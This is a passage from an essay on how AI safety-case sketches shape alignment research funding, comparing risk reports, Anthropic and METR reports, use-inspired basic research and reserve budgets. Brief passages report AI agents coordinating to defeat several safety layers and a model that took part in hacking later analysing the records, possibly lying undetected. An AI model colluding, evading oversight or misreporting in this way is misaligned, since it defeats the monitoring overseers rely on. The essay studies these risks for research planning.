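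Dung and Mai reasoned about the techniques and did not measure how often they fail. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety tests, on which companies now rely heavily. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, has no weakness to deception or collusion according to the table, but may be prone to both according to the text.

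Shared weaknesses harm a safety case when one method is supposed to back up another, as with the four layers of protection that OpenAI describes. They do not harm a case like the debate sketch, in which all four claims must hold. If each claim is 90% likely, the chance that all four hold is 66% when they are independent, but 90% if they would all fail together.

Coordination between agents could defeat several layers at once, even if exploration hacking were solved. It would threaten debate, training on AI ratings and monitoring by AI systems, and it could hamper the investigation afterwards. METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because the records were too large to read by hand. According to Mother Jones, the team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected any.

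Dung and Mai therefore suggest that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less reliable on their own. Suppose an existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding a second one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves only a 2% chance. A funder working from a single sketch cannot see this difference, because it depends on what else developers will use.

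### Finding gaps and proving there are none

Supporters of safety cases can fairly reply that the method also finds gaps. Clymer found the spreading fault this way. Barrett and colleagues report that in the RobotCorp exercise, asking whether they understood the system well enough led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They challenged their own claim that the company could withdraw the agent in time, asking what would happen if the agent's abilities grew while the case was still valid, or if its code was already in robots that customers had bought. They also found that an attack on the tools and processes behind a safety case could itself lead to harm.

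RobotCorp is fictional, and the people who ran the exercise were also developing the method, but the exercise shows that writing a safety case can uncover a route to misalignment that its writers had not considered.

The routes to misalignment that a sketch considers depend largely on where its writer starts. The survey's organiser distinguished sketches that begin with a safety goal from those that begin with a technique and ask what assurance it could give. Clymer was thinking about a comprehensive case, so he had to ask what else could go wrong. The debate sketch begins with a technique, so it is good for finding debate's weak points, but a writer could fill every gap in it without having a reason to think about banks or message boards.

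Even a writer who starts from the goal cannot easily tell when the analysis is complete. Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the cyberattack template, say that completeness is hard to claim for any safety analysis of frontier AI because the systems are opaque, open-ended and able to take a very large range of actions. Nobody can list everything an agent might do when it can write and run its own programs, and nobody can yet read its internals well enough to rule most of it out.

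OpenAI attributes the difficulty of making AI safety cases rigorous to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A list of routes to misalignment that was complete for one model might be incomplete for its successor, which is a reason to distrust any research agenda that treats a finished list of gaps as a list of everything that needs work. Risk reports and test suites are affected just as much as safety cases, so this is no reason to prefer them.

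It may still be possible to estimate how complete a list of misalignment routes is. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams could search for misalignment routes separately and compare their lists. If one found 12, the other found 10, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, of which the teams had found 16. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams focused mainly on deceptive systems, as most published sketches do, their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate of missing routes would be too low.

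## Other ways to guide research, and ways to limit the distortion

A funder who doubts that published safety-case sketches are complete could ask developers for evidence of danger as well as safety, and fund whatever that evidence shows to be missing. The funder could also treat a future safety case as loose inspiration for basic science, or keep using the sketches but set aside some money for work that doesn't fit them.

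### Risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt wants AI companies to publish risk reports rather than focus on safety cases. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* describes a report that gathers the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, now and in the near future. It would cover whether the company kept its commitments, what incidents occurred, what employees think about the danger, and which risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The company would not have to say how large the risk is.

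Besides his worry about how writing a safety case affects researchers, Greenblatt gives three reasons. He does not expect companies to write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most, so he thinks the underlying evidence will matter more. People also disagree so much about those risks that he thinks gathering evidence is more useful than arguing for one conclusion. Finally, he thinks current safety policies are so weak and vague that checking whether a company follows them is not enough.

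Joshua Clymer agrees for the near term, although he led much of the early work on AI safety cases. In his reply to the January 2026 survey, he said that safety cases take more work and restrict development more, which makes them harder to achieve politically. He would rather companies report the risks they observe than try to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

Greenblatt also discusses an objection about the burden of proof. Companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. If a risk report then finds no compelling evidence of danger, people may conclude that development should continue, whereas a company's failure to make a safety case suggests that development should stop. Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that emphasising safety cases would produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead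 to strong action. He suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. Researchers would still get the list of holes that makes a safety-case sketch useful to them, and the report would still include evidence that fits none of the safety case's claims.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's reports show how this works in practice, although they do state a level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave almost the same rating in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. After reading an unredacted version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

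METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's reporting that month, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

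Either tailoring or honest carelessness could have produced a report like this, and the review does not establish which did. But the report is evidence that a risk report, like a safety case, can state a favourable conclusion on weak evidence.

In its next report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi found it moderately reassuring that the company had disclosed so many mistakes, provided it had not left out the worst ones.

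Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds between the reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Whatever the reason for the change, a company that fully reports an unwelcome fact can still choose the standard by which readers judge it.

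The August report is also organised much like a safety case. It lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, then argues that the risk from each is low. Many of these arguments depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. One reader thought Anthropic's only argument for treating unlisted pathways as low-risk was that it had tried its best to think of others. Another commentator suggested adding a section on which risks Anthropic did not consider and why.

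### Pressure without a pause

Tailoring probably depends more on what a conclusion would lead to than on what the document is called. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy said the old version put staff under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise could have required a costly pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he expected staff to find it easier to be honest in a risk report that does not commit the company to pausing.

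Without that commitment, though, the company has less reason to fund the research that would let it avoid a pause. The same employee said that researchers had prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, largely because the old policy required strong protection. He also worried that the policy's security requirements had shifted attention toward guarding the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and away from more ordinary security work. This is unusually direct testimony that a safety requirement redirected work inside an AI company, with both good and bad results. But he had led the change he was explaining, so he had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults.

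Anthropic now uses a separate roadmap to direct its safety work, with goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. Choosing achievable goals should keep staff from wasting effort on impossible targets, but it also favours problems that already look tractable.

Risk reports would mainly create demand for research on current systems. METR recommended larger and better-designed staff surveys, and earlier indicators of AI progress. Anthropic also needs new tests, because its clearest evaluations no longer register improvements. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said that his team had previously written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. Working on a real deployment changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", which he thought was useful. Work such as the proofs behind the debate sketch would probably receive less attention,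 because it concerns systems that nobody has built. A report on one company's risks would also give researchers little reason to study a banking industry whose staff can no longer judge loans.

Greenblatt proposes independent review to counter tailoring. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would check the company's redactions, ask for missing information and comment on the risk. Ideally, they would write the report themselves while working inside the company. METR has tried something similar. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reports that it had not done so for the August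 report.

### A future safety case as inspiration

Risk reports offer little guidance to a mathematician whose work may take ten years to become useful. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (Teixeira et al., 2024) proposes using a future safety case to inspire such work. It draws on *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a 1997 book in which Donald Stokes argues that people wrongly treat basic and applied science as competitors. Louis Pasteur studied microorganisms both to understand fundamental biology and to solve public health problems. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research, and wanted governments to support more of it.

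Teixeira and colleagues think AI safety lacks the basic science that a strong safety case would need. The US nuclear regulator requires designers of new reactors to show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can calculate this because they understand nuclear physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so Teixeira and colleagues regard robust safety cases for very advanced systems as hypothetical for now.

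They also describe a safety case as a boundary object, something different groups can work on together while each understands it in its own way. Their example, from the historian Peter Galison, is the development of radio transmitters in the Second World War. Physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electromagnetic theory, engineers saw a design problem, and the government saw a military necessity. A safety case could similarly give applied scientists something to build, basic scientists a source of questions, and policymakers a standard to write into law.

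The comparison is weaker in two respects. Physicists and engineers could switch on a transmitter to see whether it worked, but nobody can yet build the safety case that is supposed to bring these groups together. The war also forced people to cooperate, and one reader asked whether AI safety would need similarly large, state-led science. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the idea is unorthodox, since scholars generally use it to analyse collaborations rather than design them.

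### Agent foundations as a test case

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. Teixeira and colleagues count work on the natural abstraction hypothesis as part of the field. This hypothesis is roughly that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. They describe agent foundations as directly concerned with safety but illegible to applied scientists, because its language is unfamiliar and its connection to present-day systems is obscure. Wei Dai instead uses "illegible" for problems that are obscure to company leaders and policymakers.

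By contrast, applied scientists can immediately see the relevance of much of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Teixeira and colleagues propose explaining agent foundations in terms that applied scientists can use. For example, a theorist might show that if different models learn the same concepts, a method for detecting deception in one model is more likely to work in its successor. The theorist could then contribute to a safety case without changing research topics.

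Criteria other than safety-case requirements can also exclude agent foundations. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems that its researchers think developers would need help with to make future systems safe. The main headings include evaluation, interpretability, AI control and scalable oversight, but not agent foundations. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive. The list includes research on detecting unusual model behaviour without specifying in advance what to look for, which could help with dangers that no safety-case sketch covers.

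Teixeira and colleagues want safety cases to provide inspiration "rather than precise recipe", and they accept that researchers may move far from the original use. That freedom will be harder to maintain once funding depends on a project's link to a safety case. A reviewer choosing among hundreds of applications can easily check whether a project addresses a named gap, but not whether a safety case inspired it. Teixeira and colleagues planned to use sketches to identify gaps in knowledge and present them as open problems, and UK AISI has since done much the same. The range of its grants suggests that the approach can remain fairly broad, but a theorist whose work moves away from the stated problem may still have trouble renewing a grant.

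The geneticist Mario Capecchi took that risk in 1980. He proposed three projects to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of targeting genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded him, and he put almost all his effort into the third project, though he expected to lose his NIH funding if it failed. It worked, the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques that came from it. A funder who wants a goal to inspire research only loosely would have to promise in advance that researchers may change direction without losing their grants.

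### What scientists do with more freedom

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the effects of a similar promise. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biomedical scientists for five years and usually renews their funding at least once. It chooses "people, not projects", is lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure.

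The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. HHMI selects people who are already doing exceptionally well, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated its effect. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They excluded 49 scientists who had no good match.

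HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by an estimated 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for a paper's age. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks.

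The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists moved ahead only after four or five years. A funder who judged the programme after three years might have concluded that it made no difference.

The study was not a randomised trial, and HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. The programme combined long-term funding, freedom, tolerance of failure and expert feedback, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that detailed feedback would be hard to provide on a larger scale.

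The results are also limited as a guide to alignment, because a highly cited paper need not make an AI system safer, and the study did not test whether funders should exempt some topics from a criterion such as safety-case fit. It is therefore better evidence about how to run a reserve than about how large one should be. It supports funding people for at least five years, making the first review lenient and letting them change direction. A separate panel should probably choose them, because reviewers who mostly judge fit may keep doing so out of habit.

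### How large a reserve

The earlier three-route model can give a rough idea of how much money to reserve for the uncovered route. Suppose a funder has £30 million, so each of the model's 6 units of effort costs £5 million. As before, the covered routes start with risks of 4% and 3%, the uncovered route starts with a risk of 3%, and £10 million halves the risk on a covered route. The funder sets aside the reserve and divides the rest as well as possible between the two covered routes.

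On an optimistic view, the uncovered route is as tractable as the others, so spending £10 million on it also halves its risk. On a pessimistic view, halving the risk takes £20 million. The table shows the total remaining risk.

| Reserve | Optimistic view | Pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 10% (£3 million) | 5.15% | 5.42% |
| 20% (£6 million) | 4.99% | 5.45% |
| 30% (£9 million) | 4.95% | 5.54% |

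The best reserve is about 29% on the optimistic view and 10% on the pessimistic one. A funder who thinks the two views equally likely should reserve about 22%. A 20% reserve is attractive because it lowers risk by nearly half a percentage point if the optimistic view is right and adds almost none if the pessimistic view is right.

But these figures assume that all the reserved money goes to useful work on the uncovered route. If half goes to projects that reduce no risk, each halving of the risk costs twice as much from the reserve. The best reserve then falls to 10% on the optimistic view and to nothing on the pessimistic one. So even if the funder exempts work from the criterion, it still needs good judges to choose the researchers.

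The size of the uncovered risk matters even more. If the risk starts at 6% instead of 3%, and all the reserved money is well spent, the best reserve is 51% on the optimistic view and 43% on the pessimistic one. If it starts at 1.5%, the best reserve is about 6% on the optimistic view and nothing on the pessimistic one. Nobody knows the true figure, so a funder might reasonably start by reserving 10% to 20% and spend part of that on independent searches for missing routes.

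The funder should increase the reserve if those searches keep finding serious routes that no sketch mentions, if an incident occurs through such a route, or if reserved projects turn vague dangers into problems that others can test. That last result suggests the work is more tractable than it looked. If a new sketch covers one of these routes, the funder can pay for that work from the main budget and look for other neglected routes.

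If there is evidence that the reserved money is going to ordinary projects, the funder should first change the panel, then cut the reserve if that does not help. The funder should also cut the reserve if several capable teams study the uncovered routes and can explain why further work is unlikely to succeed. A few failed projects, or three years without a major result, would not be enough reason to cut it, since Azoulay and colleagues' study suggests that a reserve of this kind could look unproductive for that long and still succeed.
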